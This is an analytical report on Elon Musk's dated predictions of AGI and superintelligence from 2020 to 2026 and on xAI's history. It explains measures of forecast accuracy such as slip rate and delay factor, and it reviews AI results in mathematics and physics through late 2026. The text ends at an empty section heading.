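# Elon Musk's predictions of imminent AGI and xAI's plan for a software company run by AI

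## Musk, xAI and the terms of the predictions

Elon Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he founded xAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company. Since 2020 he has repeatedly predicted dates by which AI would be smarter than any human. In August 2025 he announced a plan for Macrohard, a software company in which AI would do all the work. He also has a much longer record of setting deadlines for self-driving cars. Many of those deadlines have passed, so readers can compare his forecasts with what happened.

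Musk has been Tesla's chief executive since 2008. He is also SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before it could sell shares to the public. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of the votes after the sale. So when Musk gives a date for something xAI is to build, he is talking about work he can order, fund and reorganise, though he can't ensure that the research succeeds.

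### xAI from 2023 to 2026

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers, several of them from Google DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That November the company released the first of its Grok large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. xAI later merged with two other companies that Musk already controlled. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network that was called Twitter when he bought it in 2022, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. According to sources cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

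SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion. A day later, ABC News' *From rockets to brain implants* (2026) introduced Musk as the first trillionaire.

The company changed its name twice in 2026, first to SpaceXAI in July. On 4 October a user of X asked Musk whether SpaceXSI might be better, and he answered, "Yes, we will make that change." Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) connects the change with a campaign by President Trump, who had told the UN General Assembly in September that US documents would start using "super" in place of "artificial". By late October the legal name was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", however modest, so the new name is not a claim about what the company's models can do. xAI remains the simplest name for the business at every date.

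None of the 11 researchers who started xAI with Musk still works there. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, eight days after the sale to SpaceX, and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day of Wu's announcement. In mid-March, when two were left, Musk said that he was rebuilding the company from the ground up, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. The last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had left by 28 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), which drew on reporting by Business Insider. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, later complained in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's IPO filing omitted the departures that followed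 the February sale, as Bloomberg reported four days after the listing in *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

These departures are weak evidence about when AI in general will overtake people, since several other companies are building it too. The departures matter more for projects that xAI had to carry out itself.

### What "smarter than any human" could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it roughly means an AI system that can handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than one job such as playing chess. Some people would use the term for a system that does most office work about as well as a typical employee. Others reserve it for one that equals the best experts in every field, or that can learn an unfamiliar trade from scratch. Musk has usually meant AI smarter than the smartest human, which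 is close to the most demanding definitions. The glossary in the share filing of his company SpaceX does not define AGI.

The phrase "smarter than the smartest human" doesn't specify which abilities count. If beating everyone at one task is enough, computers passed this threshold long ago, so the forecast would be true but uninformative. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and calculators outdid everyone at arithmetic before that.

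If the claim instead means that AI has to be better at every intellectual task, it is very strong and easier to refute than to confirm. It is false if some person still does even one task better. Confirming it would require a complete list of intellectual tasks, which nobody has. Critics can always propose another task, and defenders can always reply that it is not a real test of intelligence.

A more practical definition of AGI covers every task that a person can do at a computer. It excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and it suits measurement because a computer can record the work and a judge can compare the results. It is still demanding, because it includes long tasks that require reliability as well as skill, such as maintaining a large program for a year as customers' requirements change. Nearly everything a software company does falls under this definition, so Macrohard,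 if it worked as announced, would be strong evidence that AGI in this sense had been achieved.

The predictions are also ambiguous about whom the AI has to beat. In a hypothetical world with two people and two subjects, a chemist scores 90 in chemistry and 20 in law, a lawyer scores the reverse, and an AI system scores 70 in both. Each person averages 55, so the system is smarter than any human by average ability. But anyone with a chemistry problem should still go to the chemist, and anyone with a legal problem to the lawyer, because the system does not beat the best person in either subject. Real AI systems have this broad profile to an extreme degree, knowing something about almost every subject, so the choice between the two standards can move the date of "AGI" by years.

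Musk has also made a much larger claim, that AI will exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by a given date. Headlines can easily blur this collective claim with the individual claim that AI will be smarter than any single human by a given date. It is not obvious how to measure combined intelligence, but one way is to add up thinking. If a system were exactly as able as one person and worked fifty times as fast, 160 million copies running at once would equal eight billion people. By that measure, the collective claim depends largely on how many chips and power stations exist. It could be true even if the individual claim were false, because enough copies of a mediocre system would add up to more than humanity even if each copy were less intelligent than a bright student.

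The other way is to compare what the two sides can accomplish. Humanity has built sciences, markets and legal systems that no one person could have produced, and a billion copies of one mind, all with the same blind spots, might not manage the same. By this measure the collective claim is harder to satisfy and harder to check. It would take something like an AI civilisation whose output an observer could compare with humanity's.

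### What makes a prediction checkable

To be checked later, a prediction needs an event, a date and a way to settle whether the event happened. Judging the forecaster as well as the forecast also requires a stated confidence. Few public statements by anyone include all four. An invented example that does is: "There is an 80% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will outscore every human entrant in this contest, going by the organisers' published results."

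Speakers leave out their confidence more often than any other part of a prediction. If a forecast event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 60% chance loses little credit, while someone who gave it 99% has made a serious error. A person who says only that something "will" happen sounds 99% sure but can later claim to have meant 60%. Qualifiers such as "probably" help a little, but listeners still have to guess the number.

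A prediction is also different from a goal. Someone who predicts an outcome believes it will happen, and is wrong if it doesn't. But one can sensibly pursue a goal that will probably fail, and a manager may set a deadline to make people hurry, without thinking they are likely to meet it.

SpaceX's glossary contains both goals and predictions. Terafab, a chip-making project, has a "long-term goal" of producing one terawatt of computing hardware a year. Because the goal has no date, SpaceX can't be shown to have missed it by any particular year. SpaceX also wrote that it expected its Starship rocket to begin deliveries to orbit in the second half of 2026, which is a prediction because it gives an event and a deadline. The entry on satellites that carry AI computers is less definite. SpaceX expected to begin deploying them "as early as 2028", which sets an earliest date but no deadline. The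 same glossary lists Macrohard as a platform "designed to" create a software company that AI operates, which is a statement of purpose.

In his answer about the company's name, Musk specified an event but, as Reuters noted at the time, gave no timeline. The company's account on X had the new name six days later. He kept his word, but because he had set no deadline, he could also have kept it by waiting until 2028.

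Listeners have difficulty telling goals from predictions when the same person states both about the same project. A chief executive who announces that a product will be ready next year may be setting a target for his engineers, but customers and shareholders hear a forecast and may spend money because of it. It is fair to judge such statements by their wording, so a statement that something will happen by a given date counts as a prediction, whatever the speaker privately hoped to achieve with it.

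### Hit rate, slip rate and delay factor

Three numbers describe a record of dated predictions, and each catches something that the others miss.

The hit rate is the share of predictions past their deadline that came true as stated. Suppose a builder has promised completion dates for twelve houses. Ten of the dates have passed, and he finished three of those houses on time. His hit rate is 30%, and the two houses not yet due do not count. The measure is simple, but it treats a house finished one day late the same as a house never begun, and a builder can score well by promising only easy jobs. The result also depends on whether the same date given for the same house in five interviews counts as one prediction or five.

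The slip rate measures how fast a predicted date moves from one statement to the next. It is the number of months the date has moved later, divided by the number of months between the two statements. Suppose a mayor says in January 2030 that a tram line will open in December 2031, and a year later she says September 2032. The date has moved nine months later in twelve months, so the slip rate is 9/12, or 0.75. A rate of 0 means the date has not changed, a rate of 1 means the opening is still as far off as before, and a rate above 1 means it is getting further away. A negative rate means the forecaster has moved the date earlier.

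The delay factor is the time something took divided by the time predicted for it. A team that promises a program in six months and delivers it in fifteen has a delay factor of 2.5. Only finished projects have an exact delay factor, and a list of only those projects makes the forecaster look more accurate, because it omits the worst failures. An unfinished project still sets a minimum. If the team has still not delivered the program after 24 months, its delay factor will be more than 4.

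If a project's completion date slips at a steady rate, the actual wait is a fixed multiple of the estimated one, and this multiple is the delay factor. In January 2030 the mayor's tram line was due to open in 23 months. With a slip rate of 0.75, each month that passes brings the opening only a quarter of a month nearer, so the wait is 23 divided by 0.25, or 92 months, which is four times the original estimate. The line then opens in September 2037. In general, if the slip rate is s and stays below 1, the delay factor is 1/(1 − s). The formula assumes that the slipping continues at the same pace, but real projects can slip for years and then finish quickly once somebody solves the last hard problem, and others are abandoned.

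### The levels of driving automation

Many of Musk's past deadlines concern cars, so the meaning of "self-driving" matters as much as the meaning of "smarter". Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch the road constantly and step in when needed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, despite its name, still requires this supervision in customers' cars. Level 3 lets humans look away in certain conditions, but they must take over when the car alerts them.

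At Level 4 the car needs no human to watch or take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as a particular city or fair weather. At Level 5 it has no such limits and can drive wherever a competent human could. A driverless taxi service confined to one city can therefore reach Level 4 and still be far from Level 5.

Level 2 and Level 4 differ in whether the driver is responsible for the driving, and a passenger may be unable to see the difference. A car can cross a continent without its driver touching the wheel and still be at Level 2 if the driver had to be ready to take over at every moment.

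## The dated predictions of AGI, 2020 to 2026

Musk has been predicting dates for human-level or superhuman AI since at least July 2020. In some statements he refers to AGI by name, and in others he predicts that AI will surpass any single human (the individual claim) or all humans combined (the collective claim). The table lists the main predictions in chronological order, with their outcomes as of 5 December 2026.

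| Date | Occasion | Musk's words | Event | Deadline | Strength of wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | New York Times interview | "less than five years from now" | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | An opinion ("I think") | Missed |
| May 2022 | Tweet to Jack Dorsey | "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" | AGI | 2029 | Fairly strong | Open |
| July 2023 | Live audio event on Twitter | "five or six years" | Superintelligence | 2028 or 2029 | An estimate | Open |
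| March 2024 | Post on X | "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Individual claim | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Missed |
| April 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen | "probably around the end of next year" | Individual claim | End of 2025 | "My guess", "probably" | Missed |
| April 2024 | Same interview | "probably exceed all humans in 5 years" | Collective claim | April 2029 | "I think", "probably" | Open |
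| May 2024 | Reply to Logan Kilpatrick on X | "Next year" | AGI | End of 2025 | No hedge | Missed |
| October 2025 | Post on X | "10% and rising" | Grok 5 achieves AGI | None | A stated probability | Open |
| December 2025 | Talk to xAI staff, as reported | (paraphrase only) | xAI achieves AGI | A couple of years, perhaps 2026 | "Could" | Open |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | "smarter than any human by the end of this year" | Individual claim | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might", then a firm limit | Open |
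| January 2026 | Same event | "smarter than all of humanity collectively" | Collective claim | 2030 or 2031 | "Probably" | Open |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" | Collective claim | About mid-2031 | "May" | Open |
| 31 August 2026 | Reply on X | "anything digital" | Superhuman at every digital task | End of 2027 | No hedge | Open |
| 14 September 2026 | Reply on X | (seen in translation) | Grok 5 is AGI | None | No hedge | Open |
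| 22 November 2026 | Reply on X | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Superintelligence | Already here | "Unequivocal" | A claim about the present |

In January 2026, Musk said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year, implying that it had not arrived in 2025. By his own standard, then, all four predictions whose deadlines have passed missed, and no definition of intelligence is needed to mark them that way. Three of the four date from the spring of 2024 and share a deadline, so it is fairer to count them as one repeated prediction and his record as zero out of two, which is a very small sample.

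### The first forecasts and the jump to 2025

Musk gave the earliest of these forecasts to Maureen Dowd of the New York Times, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. He expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans within five years, and thought this would cause instability rather than immediate disaster.

By 2022, Musk was predicting AGI by 2029. He tweeted to Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, that he would be surprised if it hadn't arrived by then, a claim that Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) disputed in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. His best guess was presumably an earlier year. In July 2023, on the day he announced xAI, he predicted superintelligence in five or six years, which would be 2028 or 2029.

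In March 2024 Musk moved his predicted date to 2025. He repeated it on 8 April to Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norges Bank Investment Management, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024), Fortune's report on the interview, described the new date as an acceleration from 2029 and gave one of Musk's reasons, that the shortage of chips was easing. Part of the change may come from the wording, because a person could truthfully say both "I'd be surprised if not by 2029" and "my guess is 2025" at the same time.

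The day after the interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about language models, addressed an open letter to Musk. The letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, transcribes a fuller version of Musk's argument, which rests on hardware growth. Musk said that the amount of computing equipment dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, with many software breakthroughs on top. Tenfold growth every year would mean about fifty times as much hardware by the end of 2025 as in April 2024, and tenfold growth every nine months would mean about two hundred times as much.

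Musk didn't say how much hardware an AI smarter than any human would need, so even with a correct growth rate, nobody could use his argument to pick 2025 over 2027 or 2030. But if hardware really grows tenfold a year, a forecaster who underestimates the requirement by a factor of a hundred will be only two years early, which partly excuses him.

### "Next year", from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, asked Musk on X how long it would be until AGI. Musk replied, "Next year." Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) mentioned the exchange in December 2025 while covering a newer forecast. Business Insider had reported that Musk told xAI's staff the company could achieve AGI within the next couple of years, and maybe as soon as 2026. Any laboratory could have made the 2024 forecast come true, but the newer one was specifically about xAI.

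Musk made his clearest prediction of AI smarter than any individual human at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when he said there "might" be such AI by the end of the year. MITSMR Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* transcribes his next sentence as beginning, "I would say no later than next year, probably by 2030 or 2031", before he says that AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively. That punctuation gives one event two incompatible deadlines. The sentence makes sense only if "no later than next year" finishes the previous thought. On that reading, Musk gave the end of 2026 as a possible date for AI smarter than any human and the end of 2027 as the latest, and predicted that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031.

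On that reading, the Davos remark is unusually useful because it contains both an early and a late date for the same event. The headline over the transcription omitted the "might" and the second date.

On 31 August 2026, replying on X to the software executive Guillermo Rauch, Musk wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". He excluded physical work, which requires "shaping atoms". His prediction is close to the practical definition of AGI as the ability to do every task that a person can do at a computer, except that AI would have to outperform people, not just match them.

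The August claim is narrower than the one he made to Tangen because it leaves out physical work, but it is stricter in almost every other way. The 2024 wording arguably allows for an AI that is smarter than any one human on average but still loses to specialists in their own subjects. Under "anything digital", the prediction would be false if a good human professional still beat every AI system at even one digital task at the end of 2027.

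### All humans combined

Musk's prediction that AI will surpass humanity collectively has changed more in meaning than in how far off he says this is. In April 2024 he spoke of "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI", which suggests adding up all the thinking that machines can do and comparing it with humanity's total. At Davos he said "smarter than all of humanity collectively", which could just as well refer to what AI and humanity can each achieve. He returned to a total in a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, quoted him as saying that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about and around five years". His wording had also become less certain, from "will probably exceed" to "may exceed".

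Reports of the Economist interview blurred the two claims. Ingham's headline dropped "the sum of", although her article kept it. A Chinese transcript published by 赵 in *马斯克最新访谈：AI可能灭绝人类* omitted the phrase, so Musk appeared to expect AI to pass human intelligence in about five years. Readers who took this for his claim about individual humans would wrongly conclude that he had pushed that prediction back from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2031 in six months.

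The transcript contains two further forecasts with a ten-year horizon. Minton Beddoes asked about human control of events in ten years, and 赵 understood Musk to answer that people were unlikely still to have it. Musk compared humans with chimpanzees, which could hardly stay dominant over a species so much more intelligent. He also expected material abundance by about 2036, provided that nothing like a global nuclear war intervened. Both forecasts assume that the collective claim comes true no more than a few years late.

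### Grok 5

Since the autumn of 2025, Musk has tied AGI to one product. In September he wrote that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, its next major model, and that he had never thought so before. In October he put the probability at 10% and rising. Musk rarely states his confidence as a number, and this one was low enough that Grok 5 falling short of AGI would be little evidence against his estimate.

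Musk was much more confident about when the model would be released. In August 2025 he said that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year, and by November he had moved it to the first quarter of 2026. xAI instead released a series of smaller updates: Grok 4.1 in November 2025, then 4.20 in February 2026, 4.3 in April, 4.5 in July, 4.6 in August and 4.7 on 21 September. Grok 4.7 was still the newest version in late November. Musk had first promised Grok 5 within a little under five months, and more than fifteen months had passed without it, so its delay factor is already above 3.

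A week before the release of Grok 4.7, Musk answered questions on X about how it compared with competitors. The Chinese technology site IT之家 translated his answers in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He placed Grok 4.7 roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and below the newer Opus 5.1, and said its multimodal performance (its handling of images and other material as well as text) needed fixing. He said Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, 4.9 might be in the same class as OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything then in existence.

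By Musk's account, xAI was behind two rivals and needed two more versions to match their stronger models, assuming those rivals released nothing better in the meantime. There is good reason to believe him, since chief executives seldom gain by ranking their own product below a competitor's.

Musk's next prediction came when a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI. According to a Chinese translation, he replied that AGI would be Grok 5. The article's headline softened this to Grok 5 having hopes of achieving AGI, but the translated reply has no such qualification. Eleven months earlier, he had put the chance at one in ten, and the model was expected within a few months. His new statement gave no release date, so the prediction has no deadline, and xAI can keep it open by choosing which model to call "Grok 5".

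In a nearer-term prediction from the same series, Musk had said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week. It was to have 2.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Ten weeks later, xAI had not released the model, though a company still has to refine and test a model after training it.

### From prediction to announcement

"Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," Musk wrote on X on 22 November 2026. "Welcome to the Singularity." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself so fast that people can no longer foresee where technology is going. Mark (2026) quoted and linked to the post in *Elon Musk*, on an investment blog. In *Welcome to the Singularity*, on the forum Free Republic, srmanuel (2026) identified it as a reply to Liv Boeree, a former poker professional who makes programmes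 about AI and other risks.

Six days later Musk answered "Yes" when the maker of a viral video asked whether the singularity had come. According to RT en Español's *Elon Musk coincide* (2026), the video counted 333 mathematical problems solved since 1880, 149 of them (45%) in 2026. That concentration is striking, but mathematics is only one of the many subjects the individual claim covers.

It is hard to know how literally to take these posts. President Trump uses "super intelligence" so broadly that the term alone would mean little, though "unequivocal" suggests that Musk meant something stronger. Musk certainly used "singularity" loosely. In another post from 22 November, listed by srmanuel, he welcomed people to the singularity because version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was supposedly 25 times safer. A safer driving system has no obvious connection with machines redesigning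 themselves.

Taken at face value, the announcement also conflicts with his earlier statements. In mid-September he had expected Grok 5 to be AGI. Grok 5 had not been released by November, so if superintelligence had arrived, either someone else had built it or xAI had it in private. On 31 August he had also expected AI to need until the end of 2027 to do everything digital at a superhuman level. Either he had brought that date forward by a year in twelve weeks, or "unequivocal super intelligence" was a lower standard than "anything digital". The second explanation seems likelier, since he had often used broad terms for AI without defining them.

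If Musk is right about November, his Davos prediction will have come true with weeks to spare, and his 2024 prediction will have been about eleven months late. The slip rates that follow would then show that he kept moving his date later until shortly before the event. The rates are calculated only from his statements, so they are the same whether or not he is right.

### How fast the dates moved

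Musk's slip rate depends heavily on which two statements one compares.

| Claim | Earlier statement | Later statement | Date moved by | Time between | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | April 2024: end of 2025 | August 2026: end of 2027 | 24 months later | 29 months | 0.8 |
| Individual | April 2024: end of 2025 | January 2026: end of 2026 | 12 months later | 21 months | 0.6 |
| Individual | January 2026: 2027 at the latest | August 2026: end of 2027 | 0 | 7 months | 0 |
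| Individual or similar | July 2020: July 2025 | August 2026: end of 2027 | 29 months later | 73 months | 0.4 |
| AGI, then individual | May 2022: end of 2029 | April 2024: end of 2025 | 48 months earlier | 22 months | −2.2 |
| AGI, then individual | May 2022: end of 2029 | August 2026: end of 2027 | 24 months earlier | 51 months | −0.5 |
| Collective | April 2024: April 2029 | July 2026: July 2031 | 27 months later | 27 months | 1.0 |

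The figure of 0.8 covers the period when Musk was running an AI company and giving dates often, and it is probably the best single summary of the individual claim. For every month that passed, the predicted date moved about 25 days later. At that rate the delay factor would be nearly 6, and the 21 months that Musk gave Tangen in April 2024 would become about ten years, ending around 2034. Starting from the New York Times interview instead gives a delay factor of 1.7 and an arrival in late 2028. Neither result should be taken as a forecast of AGI. Both calculations use the same final statement, from August 2026, and they differ by more than five years because their starting points differ.

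Musk's predicted date for AGI has moved earlier since May 2022, when he forecast 2029. That is his oldest forecast whose deadline has not passed, and it may prove more accurate than the ones that replaced it.

The rate of 0.8 also depends on treating "smarter than any one human" and "anything digital at a superhuman level" as the same prediction, though the August version is harder to satisfy. Some of the 24-month slip may therefore reflect the higher standard. Musk used nearly the same words in the Tangen interview and at Davos, so those two predictions give the cleanest comparison. The rate between them is about 0.6 using his earlier Davos date and 1.1 using the later one, the end of 2027. From Davos to August, the earlier date gives a rate of 1.7 and the later date gives no slip.

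Musk expected the collective claim to come true in five years when he spoke in 2024 and in January 2026, and in about five years when he spoke in July 2026. The predicted date therefore moved back one year for each year that passed, which is a slip rate of 1, and the delay factor has no finite value at that rate. But "five years" is a round number. If each statement could be off by six months in either direction, the true rate lies anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.4.

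A high slip rate doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake. Suppose a machine part has the same chance of breaking each month, however old it is, and an engineer correctly expects an even chance of failure within 21 months. There is about a 38% chance that the part will still be working 29 months later. If it is, the engineer should again give it an even chance of failing within the next 21 months. The predicted date will have slipped at a rate of 1, even though both forecasts were correct.

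Musk's reasoning doesn't fit that case very well. He argued that AI was coming soon because hardware and software were improving at a tremendous rate. If so, the chance of a breakthrough should rise every month, and the expected wait should shorten with each month that passes without one. A forecaster who believes in acceleration but keeps predicting the event five years away has either learned of obstacles or is using "five years" to mean "fairly soon".

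### Marcus's charge of moving the dates

Two days after Musk's post about digital tasks, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compared it with the April 2024 interview. "Essentially, all he did was quietly push back the date," Marcus wrote, referring to the change from 2025 to 2027. Marcus called this Musk's usual method, predicted that Musk would quietly move more dates, and blamed journalists for reporting each new forecast without mentioning the old one. In his view, Musk's forecasts always err in the direction that raises the share price. Marcus had offered Musk bets on both occasions and received no reply.

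Marcus is right on the main point. Musk did say 2025, it didn't happen, and in his August post he gave 2027 without mentioning the earlier date. Marcus's "All he did" goes too far, because the later prediction sets a different and mostly harder test. Marcus also began his comparison in 2024, which leaves out the period when Musk's date moved four years in the other direction. Some of the press did address Musk's record. Morris warned in April 2024 that Musk's forecasts were often premature, especially about things he was trying to sell, and Gizmodo put the failed 2025 prediction in the headline of its story about 2026.

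A defender of Musk can reply that he labelled many of these statements as guesses. In the interview with Tangen, he used "My guess" and "probably" in the same sentence. If "probably" meant a 70% chance, he was allowing a 30% chance that 2025 would end without such an AI, and one miss of that kind would not discredit him. Newspapers also tend to drop the qualifications. In its 2024 headline, Fortune reported Musk as predicting that AI "will be" smarter than humans by the next year.

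This defence works well for the April 2024 prediction but badly for several others. Musk did not hedge when he told Kilpatrick "Next year", or when he wrote in the August 2026 post that Marcus was attacking that AI "will be able to" do anything digital. At Davos he hedged the first date, then added a limit without hedging it. Hedging also doesn't explain why the replacement date is so often a year or two away. Someone who wrongly guessed the end of 2025 has learned something about how hard the problem is, or about how well he can judge it, and might be expected to say which of the two he has learned.

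## Whether AI had passed the smartest humans by December 2026

Musk's claim that AI will be smarter than any single human can be read in at least three testable ways. It could mean that AI beats the best humans at some hard intellectual tasks, at most tasks people do at a computer, or at all of those tasks.

| AI beats the best humans at | By the end of 2025 | By the end of 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
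| Some hard intellectual tasks | True, but computers had managed this in chess by 1997 | True, and now in research mathematics |
| Most tasks done at a computer | Almost certainly false | Not shown |
| All tasks done at a computer | False | Almost certainly false |

The verdicts for 2026 date from 5 December, and a model released before the year ends could still change them. Even if AI has clearly not passed the smartest humans by the end of 2026, Musk's Davos prediction would remain open, because he gave 2027 as the latest date. All three readings exclude physical work, so the state of robotics doesn't affect them.

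### What AI could do at the end of 2025

In 2025 AI was a useful assistant in research mathematics, but it had not solved a famous problem. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the right area might have reached any one of these results in a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it worked quickly and across more areas than any one mathematician has mastered.

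On 20 May 2026, almost five months after Musk's deadline, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) judged this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians improved substantially on the result within weeks.

Professional forecasters were also well ahead of the best AI systems in mid-2025. If AI had not overtaken the best people in mathematics or forecasting, where success is fairly easy to check, it had probably not overtaken them in most other computer work either. This is a judgement, because nobody measured all that work, but Musk's remarks in January 2026 are consistent with it.

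### The proofs of autumn 2026

The evidence for Musk's claim became much stronger in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The model proved that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

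On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well computers can solve optimisation problems approximately. Suppose an organiser wants to split a large crowd into two rooms so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up apart. Nobody has found a fast way to find the best split, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. But a known fast method always separates at least about 87.8% as many pairs as the best split would. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more than that is NP-hard too, and it sets similar limits for many other problems.

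Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper on the day of its release. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Her description suggests that the model did more than combine known methods faster than people could. Human researchers were still making progress, and three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

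The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers but follow no obvious pattern. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates the number of primes up to any given number. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. A proof has to guarantee a similarly small error however far one counts, so checking individual numbers cannot prove the hypothesis.

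AI models went from partial results on the Riemann hypothesis to a full proof in about three months. The hypothesis says that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of Riemann's zeta function, all lie on one line. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove this but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October AI had proved that no zero was more than 3/8 away from the line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis made with Claude.

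Alpöge's proof is a program of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the program, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

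The Riemann proof is weaker evidence for Musk than its fame suggests, because Alpöge contributed to it. He guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge had Claude begin with an easier setting, then steered it towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). So an expert and an AI system together did what no expert had done alone. The Unique Games proof is better evidence of what AI can do with little help.

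Within days, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ, solving an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The next day OpenAI settled how fast the work of multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers) must grow with their size, a question open since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, compared that week with how he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity. He hoped that it would affect only "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

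These results put AI ahead of the best humans at solving many precisely stated problems, though a list of successes doesn't show how many others the models tried and failed to solve. The main limit of the evidence is that most work at a computer is less precisely stated, and no program can certify that the work is right.

### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

Mathematicians had worked on the famous problems for decades, so solving them shows AI at its most impressive but gives little evidence of how reliable it is on ordinary research. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for problems from current physics research whose answers nobody could look up or guess, and collected 50. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

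One problem requires adapting a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Given only the question, an agent has to find the paper, rework the equations, write a program to solve them and handle the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day for this, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

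GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the three other agents solved between 21 and 34. Without web search, Astra and Opus each solved 46. Graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but in each case Astra was right and the specialist had made the mistake.

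No people took the test, so the comparison with experts rests on estimates of how long experts would take. Each agent attempted each version only once, so a second run might give a slightly different score. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that models had already been exposed to parts of the solutions.

Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, which range from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Astra therefore outscores any individual physicist across the whole set. The researchers conclude that the best agents also match specialists working on problems in their own fields, and suggest that some agents may already be better at concrete calculation.

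### Forecasting world events

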